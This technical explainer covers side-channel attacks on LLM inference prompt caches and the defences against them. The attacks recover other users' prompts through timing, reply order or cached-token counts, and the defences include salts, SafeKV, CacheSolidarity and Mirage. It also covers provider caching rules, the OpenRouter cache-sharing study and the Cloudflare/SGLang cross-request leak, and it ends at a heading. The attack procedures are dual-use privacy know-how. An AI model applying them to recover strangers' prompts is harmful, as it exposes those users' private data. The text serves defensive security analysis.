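Wu and colleagues report these results as success rates of 95% without background knowledge and 99% with the template, but they count partly recovered prompts as successes. The number of guesses also varied more between tokens than the averages show. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but the token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093, or 24 with some background knowledge.

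The request counts exclude filler requests. In one example, an attacker who knows the template of a fitness prompt recovers the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests. But by the researchers' rule, the attacker must also send more filler requests than the server runs at once, which was 16, both before and after the guesses. If each guess were sent separately, as in their cost experiment, the 60 guesses would need at least 2,040 filler requests.

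The attack also needs the victim's data to stay in the cache until the attacker has finished. Other traffic made little difference with up to 200 simulated users, each sending 40 requests every three hours. With more users, it began to push the victim's data out too early. Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public cloud, where the attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's.

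### How practical is reconstruction?

Neither study reconstructed a prompt from a live commercial service. Gu and colleagues tried but could not, and they give two reasons. First, the attacker has to guess every token correctly, because a cache hit needs an exact match from the first token onwards. An attacker who gets each token right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting a hundred in a row. Second, testing a guess puts it in the cache, so if the attacker repeats a measurement to reduce noise, a fast reply may only reflect their own earlier request.

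Gu and colleagues argue that the set-up of Song and colleagues' experiment avoided these difficulties. The attack ran locally, without internet delays, and the guessing model was trained on prompts of the same kind as the targets. The attacker also cleared the cache between measurements and, by Gu and colleagues' count, needed over 200 measurements per token. The current version of Song and colleagues' paper gives 111. Gu and colleagues concluded that such attacks were "currently unlikely to be real-world privacy threats".

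The objection about network delay is easy to put into numbers. Averaging $n$ measurements whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves an error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to the size of a timing gap $\Delta$ takes about

$$n \approx \left( \frac{\sigma}{\Delta} \right)^2$$

measurements. If the noise is 100 milliseconds and one token makes a difference of 0.45, $n$ is about 50,000, for a single guess. That helps explain why Gu and colleagues could detect a match of thousands of tokens on commercial APIs but couldn't reliably detect one additional token.

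The assumption that an attacker can clear the cache is stronger for some targets than for others. Song and colleagues cleared it by sending unrelated requests until the old entries were evicted, which also removes the text the attacker wants to read. This hardly matters for a chatbot's system prompt, which the attacker can put back by sending the chatbot another message, but the attacker cannot restore a stranger's one-off question. On a large service, the attacker would also have to displace a lot of other users' data. The researchers did not try this on live systems for ethical reasons.

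Using the order of replies instead of their timing avoids part of the problem, because each guess needs only one trial. The attacker doesn't have to repeat a guess and read back the cache entry their own first try created. But this attack depends on a particular scheduling rule, while timing works under any.

The objections are weakest when the attacker knows most of the prompt, as Gu and colleagues concede for templates in which users enter private details. A template supplies all the text up to the first blank, and the blank may have only a few plausible values. A wrong step is then less serious, because if every value on the short list misses, the attacker knows that something earlier was wrong. Known text after the blank also helps, because a correct value extends the match through that text and produces a larger timing gap than a single token would.

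Private details can often be guessed from context, even without a fixed template. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) used an automatic detector to look for personal information in four collections of prompts. It flagged 19% to 27% of prompts in the three collections of conversations and 76% in a set of training instructions. When they hid these details, a standard language model recovered them from the surrounding words in 23% to 53% of cases. This experiment did not test whether an attacker could confirm such guesses on a real server.

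The size of the units in which a server matches text also affects how hard the attack is. SGLang compares single tokens, but vLLM reuses only full blocks, usually of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to get a whole block right before seeing any difference. Song and colleagues simulated a minimum unit of sharing as a defence. With single tokens, their attack recovered 91.5% of targets at about 215 queries per recovered token, including queries spent on failed attempts. With units of four, it recovered 49.0% at about 471. Larger units make the attack slower and less reliable, but each correct guess saves more prefill and is easier to recognise.

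A semantic cache does not require an exact match. Song and colleagues ran the open-source cache GPTCache on a local system and tested whether an attacker could find out if a named person had a given illness when the victim's request was of a known type but varied in wording. One probe detected 81.4% of the matching requests, and five detected 95.4%. With five probes, the attacker also wrongly inferred a match in 15.2% of cases where the name was right but the illness was different. As a defence, the researchers replaced names and other identifiers with placeholders before the comparison, which added about 6 milliseconds to the 140 milliseconds a cache hit took.

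### Separate caches and salts

The surest defence is to let each user hit only their own cached data. An attacker on another account then gets a miss even when a guess is correct, so neither response times nor the order of replies depends on the victim's prompt. The operator does not have to recognise an attack or decide which texts are private.

vLLM can do this without building separate caches, by means of the secret salt in its block hashes. The cache salt goes into the hash of the first block, so requests with different salts share nothing, even if their text is identical. The operator chooses who has the same salt, which could be one person, a company or a group that trusts each other. vLLM's developers added the option after the disclosure of the timing leak as a security vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, in 2025. It is optional, so a server whose operator never sets a salt still shares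 its cache among all users.

Salting itself adds almost no overhead, but the server has to recompute and store text that several users have in common. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 8.3% to 38.9% for the 70-billion version. On a workload of long conversations, the increase was 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1.

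Gu and colleagues had expected only a slight slowdown, which can also be right, because the loss depends on what people send. In one set of chat logs, Chu and colleagues found a reuse rate of 25% between users and 7% within a single user's requests. Longer conversations had 9% between users and 31% within, and prompts with common instructions had 63% between users and none within. Where most of the shared text is a system prompt that everybody receives, an operator can share only that prompt and keep everything after it separate. In a test with a common system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, this rule was slightly faster than Chu and colleagues' own system.

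Partitions do not protect users from others in the same partition, such as colleagues whose company uses a single salt. A gateway that sends many customers' requests through one account puts all those customers in the same partition. If the common system prompt is secret, sharing its cache exposes it to the attack by Song and colleagues.

### Delaying hits

A provider can also keep one cache for everyone and delay replies to cache hits so that they take as long as misses. Users lose the faster response, but the provider still saves GPU time, as Gu and colleagues point out. If hits and misses have exactly the same distribution of delays, an attacker can't learn anything about the cache from timing.

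Random noise is a weaker substitute because an attacker who can repeat a measurement can average out the noise. The time of a miss varies with the load and is sometimes very long, so Chu and colleagues argue that matching the distributions properly would make hits wait about as long as the slowest misses. Prefix caching can reduce the time to first token by up to 73%, and they expect such a delay to remove most of that benefit, though they did not test this defence.

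Delays also fail to hide some cache hits. If the server holds back only the first token while the model keeps generating, the following tokens arrive in a burst, which reveals that there was a delay. Replies to requests sent together may still arrive in an order that depends on the cache. No delay helps if the API reports the number of cached tokens or the bill shows a discount for them, since the customer can then see the hit directly.

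### Sharing only what looks harmless

In August 2025, Chu and colleagues presented SafeKV, a system that tries to keep private text in separate caches and share the rest. Every new cache block starts as private, so only the user who created it can reuse it. A background process then checks the text and makes the block available to everybody if it finds nothing sensitive. Users don't wait for this check, so a slow check only delays sharing.

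The check has up to three stages. Fixed patterns catch obvious items such as e-mail addresses and card numbers in a fraction of a millisecond. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, then checks for less obvious personal information in about an eighth of a second. If its result is uncertain, the large model that serves the users examines the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests reach this stage.

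A private block becomes shared only if the check misses it. Chu and colleagues write the probability of this as

$$P_{\text{leak}} = \alpha_1 \cdot \alpha_{2|1} \cdot \alpha_{3|12},$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the share of sensitive blocks that the patterns miss, and each further factor is the share that the next stage misses among those that got past the earlier ones. The product looks reassuring, but the last factor helps only when the small model knows that it is unsure. If it is confidently wrong, the large model never sees the text. Accuracy also depends on the material. The small model was right about 97% of the time on ordinary examples of personal data, but only about half the time on longer prompts where the meaning depended on context. DeepSeek-R1 was right in more than 90% of those.

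As a fallback, SafeKV divides the number of different users who hit each shared block by the total number of hits, and makes the block private again if the ratio is unusual. The paper is inconsistent about what counts as unusual. According to its design section, SafeKV withdraws the block when the ratio rises above a threshold, but according to its security analysis, it does so when the ratio stays below a threshold. The second version fits an attacker who repeatedly tests the same block from a few accounts. In the researchers' test, once the block was withdrawn, the attacker could tell hits from misses no better than chance, but had already had some time to measure.

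In more than 94% of the periods that the researchers examined, across several models, the attacker could not reliably tell sensitive hits from misses. On the long conversations, SafeKV increased the time to first token by 12% for Qwen3-235B and 34% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 50% and 118% given above for full separation. Throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches.

The check can misclassify some texts, and others are sensitive for reasons it does not look for. A company's public filings, for example, contain no bank details or medical history, so they could pass every stage. But if the secret is that a particular law firm is reading them, sharing the cached blocks with all users exposes it.

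### Cutting off a prefix after its first reuse

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues released in March 2026, records who created each cache entry and watches for reuse by other users, without analysing what the prompts mean. Promptfoo's *LLM Prefix Cache Reconstruction*, a vulnerability database entry, lists the same work as PrefixWall.

Suppose Alice and Bob use the same template with different names. Bob's request reuses Alice's entries up to the point where the names differ, and the system flags the last entry they share. From then on, anyone can reuse the template up to the flag, but beyond it people can reuse only their own entries. If Carol sends the template with a guess at Alice's name, she gets the same result whether the guess is right or wrong.

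An attacker therefore gets about one useful guess at each point where prompts diverge. A correct guess produces a cache hit and lets the attacker continue, but a wrong one sets the flag, which makes later guesses fail. Pennas and colleagues estimate that a language model would recover the private details on the first attempt in 1.5% to 5.0% of the prompts that contain them. They leave the first entry unprotected, because there is nothing before it to flag, and find private details there in at most 1.4% of prompts.

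They support the design with a theorem about two cache states that differ only in the data of entries the attacker does not own. Under the theorem, the attacker's request produces the same hits and misses in both states, provided that it hits neither the first entry nor any entry without a flag. But a request that misses the first entry of a prefix cache must miss everything after it, whatever the cache contains. The theorem as stated is therefore true almost by definition, and the case for the system depends on how the flags work and on the experiments.

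Compared with separate caches for each user, the researchers report up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency on vLLM. Part of the saving comes from switching the isolation off when timing would reveal little. Pennas and colleagues found that the gap between hits and misses grows with the model and the length of the match, and shrinks on faster GPUs and busy servers. They measure how much the two distributions of response times overlap,

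$$\int \min\left( f_{\text{hit}}(t), f_{\text{miss}}(t) \right) dt,$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. When the overlap is above a level that the operator has chosen, everybody can reuse everything. Too low a level would leave the cache open while an attacker could still learn from it. On an engine that serves the longest match first, a busy queue could also give the attacker the order of replies just when the response times become useless, and the overlap does not measure that.

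Someone who already has a complete document may need only one guess, because they can send it once and see whether the whole text hits the cache. The flags prevent this only if an earlier request has set one before the document begins, for example at the end of a common system prompt. That flag also stops honest users from sharing the cached document.

### Delaying only suspicious requests

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, keep the entire cache shared and delay replies only after a user has tried several continuations of the same protected text. They start from the observation that an attacker has to try many of them. If a secret has an entropy of $H$ bits and each test reveals at most $C$ bits, recovering it with near certainty takes at least

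$$k \ge \frac{H}{C}$$

tests. A secret with a million equally likely values has about 20 bits, so it needs at least 20 yes-or-no answers, and guessing one value at a time would usually take far more.

Mirage keeps a score for each user and each protected prefix. A new continuation adds a weight $\omega$, and the score decays while the user does nothing:

$$S \leftarrow \gamma^{\Delta t} S + \omega.$$

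Here $\Delta t$ is the time in seconds since the last request, and $\gamma$ is 0.995 in the main configuration. With $\omega = 1$ and a limit of 1, the first continuation gets a normal reply. A second one soon afterwards raises the score to about 2, which starts the delays. The score then takes about 138 seconds without requests to fall back to the limit.

Once the delays start, Mirage holds the start of each reply to that user about that prefix until at least about the 97th percentile of recent cache-miss times. It delays all later tokens by the same amount so that they don't arrive in a telltale burst. It also collects replies to requests sent at the same time and releases them in random order, to remove the signal that Wu and colleagues used. Meanwhile, the GPU continues with other work and still benefits from the cache.

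Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on SGLang with 500 samples and models from three families. They report that three published attacks did hardly better than random guessing, and that prefixes the operator had marked as public kept their normal speed. Isolating users instead increased the median time to first token by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, and Mirage achieved up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolation.

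The delays can also affect honest users. Each new question about a protected document counts as a new continuation, so under these rules a doctor who asks two different questions about one patient's record in quick succession gets a slow second reply. Operators can allow more continuations before the delays begin, but this also gives an attacker more guesses without delay.

Yan and Zhang argue that one free guess is harmless because it is no more likely to succeed than a guess made without timing information. The argument holds for a secret with many possible values. But if the attacker knows the template and the only blank is the patient's sex, a miss reveals the answer as surely as a hit. Testing whether a known document is cached also takes only one request. An operator can close both gaps by allowing no free guesses, but then every first request for a protected text is as slow as a miss.

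An attacker could get more chances by waiting or by opening extra accounts. Each authenticated user has a separate score, so the protection depends partly on how hard it is to open new accounts. Yan and Zhang put all anonymous traffic under one score for this reason. Against slow attackers, they rely on the cache to discard the victim's data before the attacker has made enough guesses. That is plausible for a cache that lasts a few minutes, but much less so for one that keeps data on disk for days, or for a system prompt that other users keep reloading.

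## Providers' caching rules and the OpenRouter study

The large commercial providers mostly protect their customers by keeping separate caches, but they differ in what they count as a separate customer. They can separate only the customers they know about, and many people reach models through a gateway, a company that forwards its users' requests to providers under its own account. In late 2025, Fahey tested the gateway OpenRouter and found that its users could get cache hits on each other's prompts.

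### The rules at four providers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules in their developer documentation. Google's rules for its Gemini models are in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, and DeepSeek's are on its pages *Context Caching* and *Rate Limit & Isolation*. The companies revise these pages often, so the table gives the date of each version. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract option under which a provider promises not to keep business customers' prompts and replies.

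| Provider and date | Who can share a cache | How long entries live | Where they are | Off switch | Under ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 November 2026 (ZDR terms: 6 November) | One organisation, within one processing region | GPT-5.6 and later: at least 30 minutes or 12 hours, at most 24 hours. Older models: minutes to 24 hours | Individual GPU machines, including encrypted local storage | Yes, per request, for GPT-5.6 and later | Available; cached data may stay for up to 24 hours |
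| Anthropic, 22 November 2026 | One workspace; one organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour | Memory only | Off unless requested; always on for Managed Agents | Available, except for "Covered Models" |
| Google Cloud, 30 October 2026 | One project | At most 24 hours | Memory, then encrypted durable storage | Yes, per project; durable storage has its own switch | Customers who can't allow storage at rest can switch it off |
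| DeepSeek, 11 June 2026 (user IDs: 26 November) | One account, which the customer can divide by user | Usually hours to days after last use | Disk | None mentioned | No terms mentioned |

Workspaces and projects are subdivisions a customer sets up within its organisation. At the time of the 2024 audit, everyone in an organisation shared an Anthropic cache. Anthropic has since narrowed this sharing, but a company that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock still has one cache for the whole organisation, so the rule depends on the seller as well as the model.

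Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic choose how long a cached prompt stays cheap to reuse, but the companies may keep it for longer. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write an entry for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours, and may keep either for up to 24 hours. Anthropic deletes expired entries "promptly, though not immediately". Neither company lets customers clear the cache by hand, so someone who pastes the wrong file into a prompt has to wait for it to be deleted. Each hit also restarts the lifetime of an Anthropic entry, so a colleague who tests whether a document is cached and gets a hit keeps it there for longer.

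Some newer caches are stricter about partial matches. For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI stores prefixes that end at the end of a message or at a marker the developer has placed. If a second request changes the end of a message, it can't reuse any of that message. The Stanford procedure, which changed the last 250 letters of a prompt, would probably find no caching in these models even for a single user. An attacker who guesses a prompt one token at a time would also see no change until the guess reached the end of a message.

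DeepSeek has a similar rule. When two requests share only their beginning, the second misses the cache, but the system detects the shared beginning and stores it so that a third request can use it. With long inputs, the second request can already hit the cache, because DeepSeek also stores their prefixes at fixed intervals.

### Do stored keys and values count as customer data?

Google has changed its position on caching and zero data retention during the past year. In October 2025, Google Cloud told customers that they had to switch caching off to achieve zero retention. By May 2026, it stated in *Vertex AI and zero data retention* that caching in memory "does not violate zero data retention". By the end of October 2026, it had dropped that sentence and added a second tier, on by default, which writes keys and values to encrypted storage when memory runs out. Google now tells customers that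 they can switch this tier off if their policies forbid storing customer data at rest, meaning on disks or other permanent storage. This implies that the stored keys and values are customer data.

In *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, published by OpenRouter, Clark (2025) disputed Google's original position. Clark argues that caching is not retention, even when a provider moves keys and values to SSDs, because the cached data is short-lived, usually encrypted and hard to turn back into text. Clark concedes that recent work has challenged the last point. OpenRouter's own policy is now worded more narrowly. As of 20 November 2026, it exempts "in-memory caching" from its definition of retention and does not mention SSDs.

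How hard it is to recover the text depends on who has the weights. In the first layer of a standard transformer, attention has not yet mixed any tokens together, so the value stored at position $i$ depends only on the token $t_i$:

$$v_i = W_V\, e(t_i),$$

where $e(t)$ is the vector that the model looks up for token $t$, after normalisation, and $W_V$ is the layer's value matrix. Someone with the weights can compute this for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, compare the results with the stored values, and read off the text. A thief who has only the encrypted data can't do this. The provider normally has the weights and can decrypt its own cache, so a dishonest employee with enough access could recover the prompt.

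In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. Its data documentation, however, lists cached keys and values as "application state" that OpenAI may store for up to 24 hours, even on endpoints that qualify for zero data retention (ZDR). Both statements are accurate if keys and values are not prompts, but a customer could easily read the first as ruling out this storage. For older models that offer a choice, OpenAI gives ZDR customers the shorter in-memory cache by default. GPT-5.5 does not support that setting, and it was released before OpenAI added a per-request switch to turn caching off.

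Anthropic's *API and data retention* avoids this problem by defining ZDR as storing no customer data at rest after the response, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse. Anthropic's prompt cache stays in memory, so it fits this definition. The "Covered Models" in the table have separate retention requirements. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models because it considers this necessary for security.

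OpenAI is trying to meet the same need while keeping ZDR. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for signs of misuse across related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. This lets OpenAI honour its retention promise, but the service is not stateless in the sense used here, because earlier requests can affect whether OpenAI acts on a later one.

Some smaller stores have their own rules. When a customer asks for replies in a fixed format, Anthropic caches the description of that format for up to 24 hours after its last use, even under ZDR, and warns customers not to put health information in the description. Google Cloud classifies the hashes it uses to cache Claude prompts as "Service Data", which lacks the additional protections for customer data. Nobody can recover the text from a good hash alone, but someone who has the hash and knows how Google computes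 it can check whether a guessed text produces the same hash.

### How a gateway merges its users

OpenRouter offers models from many companies through one API. By default it calls each provider with its own credentials, so the provider sees all OpenRouter users as one organisation. These users are strangers, unlike the colleagues for whom isolation by organisation makes sense, and anyone can join them by opening an account and buying credit. The provider is following its documented rule and OpenRouter is only forwarding requests, so both may miss the leak unless somebody tests for it.

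Fahey compared three routes to the same models. He called the provider directly, through OpenRouter in the default mode, and through OpenRouter with the user's own provider credentials (BYOK, or "bring your own key"). On each route, he tested a victim and an attacker sharing one account and then using different accounts, which made six scenarios. He ran each scenario at OpenAI with GPT-4o mini, at Groq with gpt-oss-20b and at Fireworks with Qwen3 8B, taking 250 pairs of measurements each time, for a total of 9,000 measurements.

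Fahey produced each pair, a miss and an attempted hit, much as the Stanford team had. The attacker's prompt matched the first 3,891 of the victim's 4,096 tokens. He counted caching as detected if the timing test from the Stanford audit gave $p < 10^{-8}$, or if more than half of the attacker's requests reported cached tokens covering over 90% of the common prefix.

These are the results for different accounts:

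| Route | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $p$ = 0.008; no hits reported | $p$ = 0.61; no hits reported | $p$ = 0.69; no hits reported |
| OpenRouter, default | $p$ = 0.002; 100% hits reported | $p$ = 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>; no counts available | $p$ = 0.61; 4.8% hits reported |
| OpenRouter, own keys | $p$ = 0.69; no hits reported | $p$ = 0.61; no hits reported | $p$ = 0.16; no hits reported |

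All three providers kept direct customers' caches separate but showed some cache sharing between OpenRouter users. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own keys, even though their requests still went through OpenRouter. This is good evidence that the shared credentials caused it.

The evidence for Groq comes entirely from the token counts. The 100% refers to responses that included a count, and Fahey does not say how many did. For Fireworks, the evidence is timing. Attempted hits between two OpenRouter users were 42 milliseconds faster on average than misses, close to the 49-millisecond difference for a single user, while direct calls from separate accounts showed no such gap.

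OpenAI's 4.8% is 12 requests out of 250, far below Fahey's threshold of half. But that threshold is too strict for this question. The prompts were random, so even one hit from another user's prompt means the cache is not isolated. Fahey does not explain the low rate. OpenRouter may have spread its traffic over several OpenAI accounts, or the two users' requests may usually have reached different machines.

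The paper also has some inconsistencies. In the text, Fahey gives $p$-values from 0.13 to 0.69 for direct calls between accounts, but his table has 0.0083 for Groq, and the 0.13 comes from the OpenAI test within one account. He also writes that Fireworks does not report token counts, yet the table marks them as detected in one BYOK test.

Groq's token counts are more convincing evidence than its response times, which are hard to interpret. Within one account, hits were slower than misses. Between accounts, attempted hits averaged 0.292 seconds and misses 0.432, although no data seems to have passed between them.

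Fahey tested only one model at each provider, so the results, now a year old, can't show how many of OpenRouter's users or models the problem affected. He chose GPT-4o mini over newer OpenAI models partly because OpenRouter did not allow one-token replies for some of them, which makes the time to first token harder to measure.

Fahey's experiment shows only that an attacker can check for a text they already have. He also warns that an attacker could reconstruct other users' prompts token by token. He credits the Stanford team with demonstrating this at major providers, but that team tried to do it and failed.

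### Leakage through cached-token counts

Providers report the number of cached tokens so that customers can check their bills and improve their prompts. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek include the count in each response, and Google's *Context caching* describes the same field for Gemini. OpenRouter passes the count on to its users, along with how much caching saved them.

An attacker who can see the number of cached tokens needs only one request, because there is no network noise to average out. The count also shows roughly where a guess went wrong. If an attacker sends a 10,000-token version of a contract and the count is 6,000, the cached version probably has the same first 6,000 tokens and differs soon afterwards.

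The counts are too coarse for an attacker to confirm one token at a time, though. On models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI ends stored prefixes at fixed intervals, every 2,048 tokens on GPT-5.5, and rounds the reported count down to a multiple of 128. An attacker must therefore guess a long stretch of text correctly before the count changes. They can still check a complete document, or a template with one short blank followed by plenty of known text.

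Removing the field would not be enough to hide cache hits, because the price also reveals them. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to write a five-minute cache entry and $0.20 to read one, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.00 on a miss and $0.02 on a hit. To hide hits completely, a provider would have to charge everyone the same price for hits and misses, and customers would no longer save money by writing prompts that the cache can reuse. If the cache is properly partitioned, the count reveals only what the customer's own group has sent, so the provider can keep both the field and the discount.

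### Why a routing hint is not a partition

A gateway can keep its users' cached data separate if the provider lets it label each request with a user and uses that label to restrict which cached data the request can match. DeepSeek's `user_id` field does this by isolating the KV caches of different users within one account. vLLM's cache salt does the same on self-hosted servers.

Fahey described OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` field as only a routing hint. It influences which machine receives a request. Users with different keys will usually reach different machines, but if two reach the same one, it compares only their tokens, so the second user can hit the first user's cached data. With keys spread evenly over $N$ machines, any two users share a machine with probability $1/N$, so if a gateway had 1,000 users and 20 machines, each user would share a machine with about 50 others. Load balancing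 can also send requests to another machine when the usual one is busy. A partition would prevent hits between users even on the same machine.

OpenAI has changed its description of the key since the study. As of November 2026, it writes that the key "separates cache reuse between groups of requests", and recommends separate keys to help prevent users from probing each other's cache. This suggests that the key partitions the cache, but for GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI mostly describes the purpose as separate "cache accounting", and it says elsewhere that a request billed at the cached price does not necessarily reuse stored data. If the key separated only the counts and charges, a user might still be able to detect another user's prompt by timing. An audit like Fahey's, with a different key for each user, could test this.

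The gateway also has to send the label. Fahey reported his findings to OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and followed up with a draft on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was then private. He sent an invitation and got no further response.

It is unclear whether OpenRouter has fixed the problem. Its caching documentation of 1 December 2026 does not mention the study or explain how it keeps users' caches apart. OpenRouter describes "sticky routing", which sends later requests in a conversation to the same provider so that they can hit the cache. It also sends the Chinese provider Z.AI a key derived from the user's account to raise the hit rate. Both features control where a request goes, and the documentation does not describe either as limiting which cache entries a request can match. Users who need isolation can call the provider directly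 or bring their own keys, the two arrangements in which Fahey found no sharing between accounts.

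## The 2026 Cloudflare leak and the 2023 ChatGPT leak

A caching rule decides which stored data a request may match, but it protects customers only if the server also reads the right memory. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, some of Cloudflare's servers read the wrong memory. As a result, Workers AI, its service for running open models, returned 155 responses from Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 that contained text from other customers' requests. The recipients had sent very long prompts and, as far as Cloudflare could tell, hadn't tried to learn anything about anyone else.

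Cloudflare explained the fault on 26 October in *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026). The developers of SGLang, the engine that ran the model, published their own post the same day.

### From an over-long prompt to another customer's text

Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, so one machine processes the prompt and another writes the reply. According to Chen and colleagues, this lets the operator tune each group for its own work, enlarge one without the other, and even use different hardware for the two. The drawback is that the KV cache has to move between machines. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains that Cloudflare moves it by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write straight into the memory of another. The decode machine reserves pages, another name for the blocks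 of a KV cache, and the prefill machine fills them.

Cloudflare offered GLM-5.3 with a context window (the longest text a model accepts) of 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280 tokens, or 65% of the window. The company had been more careful in June, when its *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) announced the previous version with a window of 262,144 tokens, although that model also supported 1,048,576. Memory was the main difficulty with models of this size. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the company compressed the weights and the KV cache to fit them in memory.

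Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but expected SGLang to refuse any prompt that did not fit. Instead, the two accounts by Cornelißen and by Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) give this sequence:

1. A customer sends a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens, roughly half a million English words. This is within the advertised window, and the decode machine reserves pages for it.
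2. SGLang finds that the prompt is too long for the prefill machine, marks the request as rejected and puts a placeholder of one token in place of the prompt.
3. The request should end here. But a later check tests only whether the request has finished, not whether SGLang has rejected it, so the request continues.
4. The prefill machine writes a single page.
5. The decode machine reads all the reserved pages. All but one of them still hold keys and values from earlier requests.
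6. The model writes a reply, and the customer receives it with HTTP status 200, the code for success.

The attention equations explain why the result was readable text and not a crash. Suppose that a page holds $P$ tokens and the decode machine has reserved room for $N$. In standard attention, the output is then

$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{P} a_j v_j + \sum_{j=P+1}^{N} a_j v'_j,$$

where the $v_j$ come from the page that prefill has just written and the $v'_j$ are left over from other prompts. The weights $a_j$ depend on the leftover keys in the same way as on new ones. Nothing in the calculation distinguishes the two, so the model continues the old text as if it were the prompt. If a page held 64 tokens, the new data would fill one page out of more than 10,600.

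SGLang had replaced the prompt that the customer had just sent, so the reply didn't draw on it. Some of the leftover pages may have come from the same customer's previous requests, particularly in a long session, which could have made a reply look more relevant than it was. The rest came from what Cloudflare called "other customers' requests made to the same model shortly before theirs". The model may have quoted these requests, summarised them or tried to answer them.

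### Why the pages still held old data

Inference engines usually do not wipe pages between requests. According to Cornelißen, they skip this step for speed, and prefix caching also depends on the old contents.

An engine could still keep pages for reuse and wipe them only when it assigns them to a new request. The added memory traffic looks modest, because a decode machine using standard attention already reads all of a request's keys and values to produce each token. Wiping the same amount of memory once would add about as much traffic as reading it for one more token. Engine developers may object that the work is wasted almost every time, because prefill normally fills the pages anyway. But on the faulty requests, the decode machine would have read zeros, so the customer would probably have received nonsense, but not somebody else's text.

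Uncleared memory is persistent state, even though nobody set it up as a store. It has no lookup or expiry date, and customers have no setting to turn it off. It is more dangerous than a working prefix cache because it can put one customer's text into another's reply. Separate caches and salts don't protect against this, because the decode machine read whatever was in its reserved pages without checking for a match. Switching off prefix caching would not have cleared those pages either.

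Disks can have the same problem. In September, a month before the GLM report, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that researchers at Accomplish had found a flaw in Cloudflare Containers, a service that runs customers' own programs. The flaw could expose data that earlier customers' programs had left on a disk.

### Why the tests missed it

Before launch, Cloudflare tested status codes, streaming and speed, but not whether the answers were correct. An over-long prompt passed these tests because the service still returned a success code and a fluent stream of text.

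A simple content test would probably have found the fault. An engineer could put a random code word into a 700,000-token prompt and ask the model to repeat it, which a model that had received only a placeholder couldn't do. The speed might also have been a clue, because prefill for 700,000 tokens is slow. Here the machine had to process just one token, so the first output token should have arrived implausibly early. A test that only sets an upper limit on the delay would have passed.

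Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, seven weeks before GLM-5.3 launched on Workers AI, saying that aborted prefill requests made the decode machine generate garbage. Cornelißen points out that the report described nonsense output, not a data leak. The mistake is understandable, because leftover pages from several prompts may produce a jumble, and on a private server any recognisable text would be the operator's own.

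### Cancelled requests that keep writing

While investigating, the SGLang team described a class of related bugs, which it called "distributed use-after-free". In ordinary programming, a use-after-free is an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. In the distributed version, one machine frees the memory and another keeps using it.

Suppose Alice cancels a request while the prefill machine is still sending her keys and values to the decode machine. The decode machine frees her pages and assigns them to Bob. But the transfer continues, so the last of Alice's data arrives in Bob's pages, and his reply may then depend on her prompt.

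A cancelled request and unlucky timing are enough to cause this kind of fault, even without a half-million-word prompt. It affected default configurations going back to SGLang's 0.4 series of early 2025, if the operator ran prefill and decode on separate servers and moved the cache with the transfer programs Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. A single server without such transfers was safe. Wiping pages before reuse would not prevent the fault, because a late write adds foreign data after the wipe. The engine has to wait until the transfer has actually ended before it reassigns the pages.

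### The repairs

Cloudflare tripled the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. It also patched SGLang to reject over-long requests before any data moves between machines, and added a check before each deployment that compares cache size with context length.

Cloudflare recommends that other operators use SGLang 0.5.22, released on 19 October, or later. Version 0.5.21 protects installations that use Mooncake or NIXL, but those with MORI need 0.5.22, and a few corrections came only in 0.5.23. Older release lines get no fixes. Cornelißen advises operators to recheck the cache size in the start-up log against the context length whenever they change the weights, their numerical precision or how they split the model across GPUs, since each affects how much memory is left for the cache.

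SGLang also has an optional checksum, a short number computed from the transferred keys and values. The decode machine compares it with what it received, and a mismatch means something has changed or gone missing. The option is off by default because it takes extra work, and it does not yet cover every model design. Even where it runs, it would miss a write that arrives after the comparison. It could detect a fault like Cloudflare's only if it covered every page the decode machine is about to read, because the one page that prefill sent was intact.

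On 4 December, LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) introduced a release that mainly clarifies the rules for compatibility and upgrades. According to *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum, the engine now refuses some settings that the 0.5 series adjusted or ignored after a warning. A similar refusal to start with a cache smaller than the context window would have prevented the Cloudflare incident.

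### What Cloudflare told its customers

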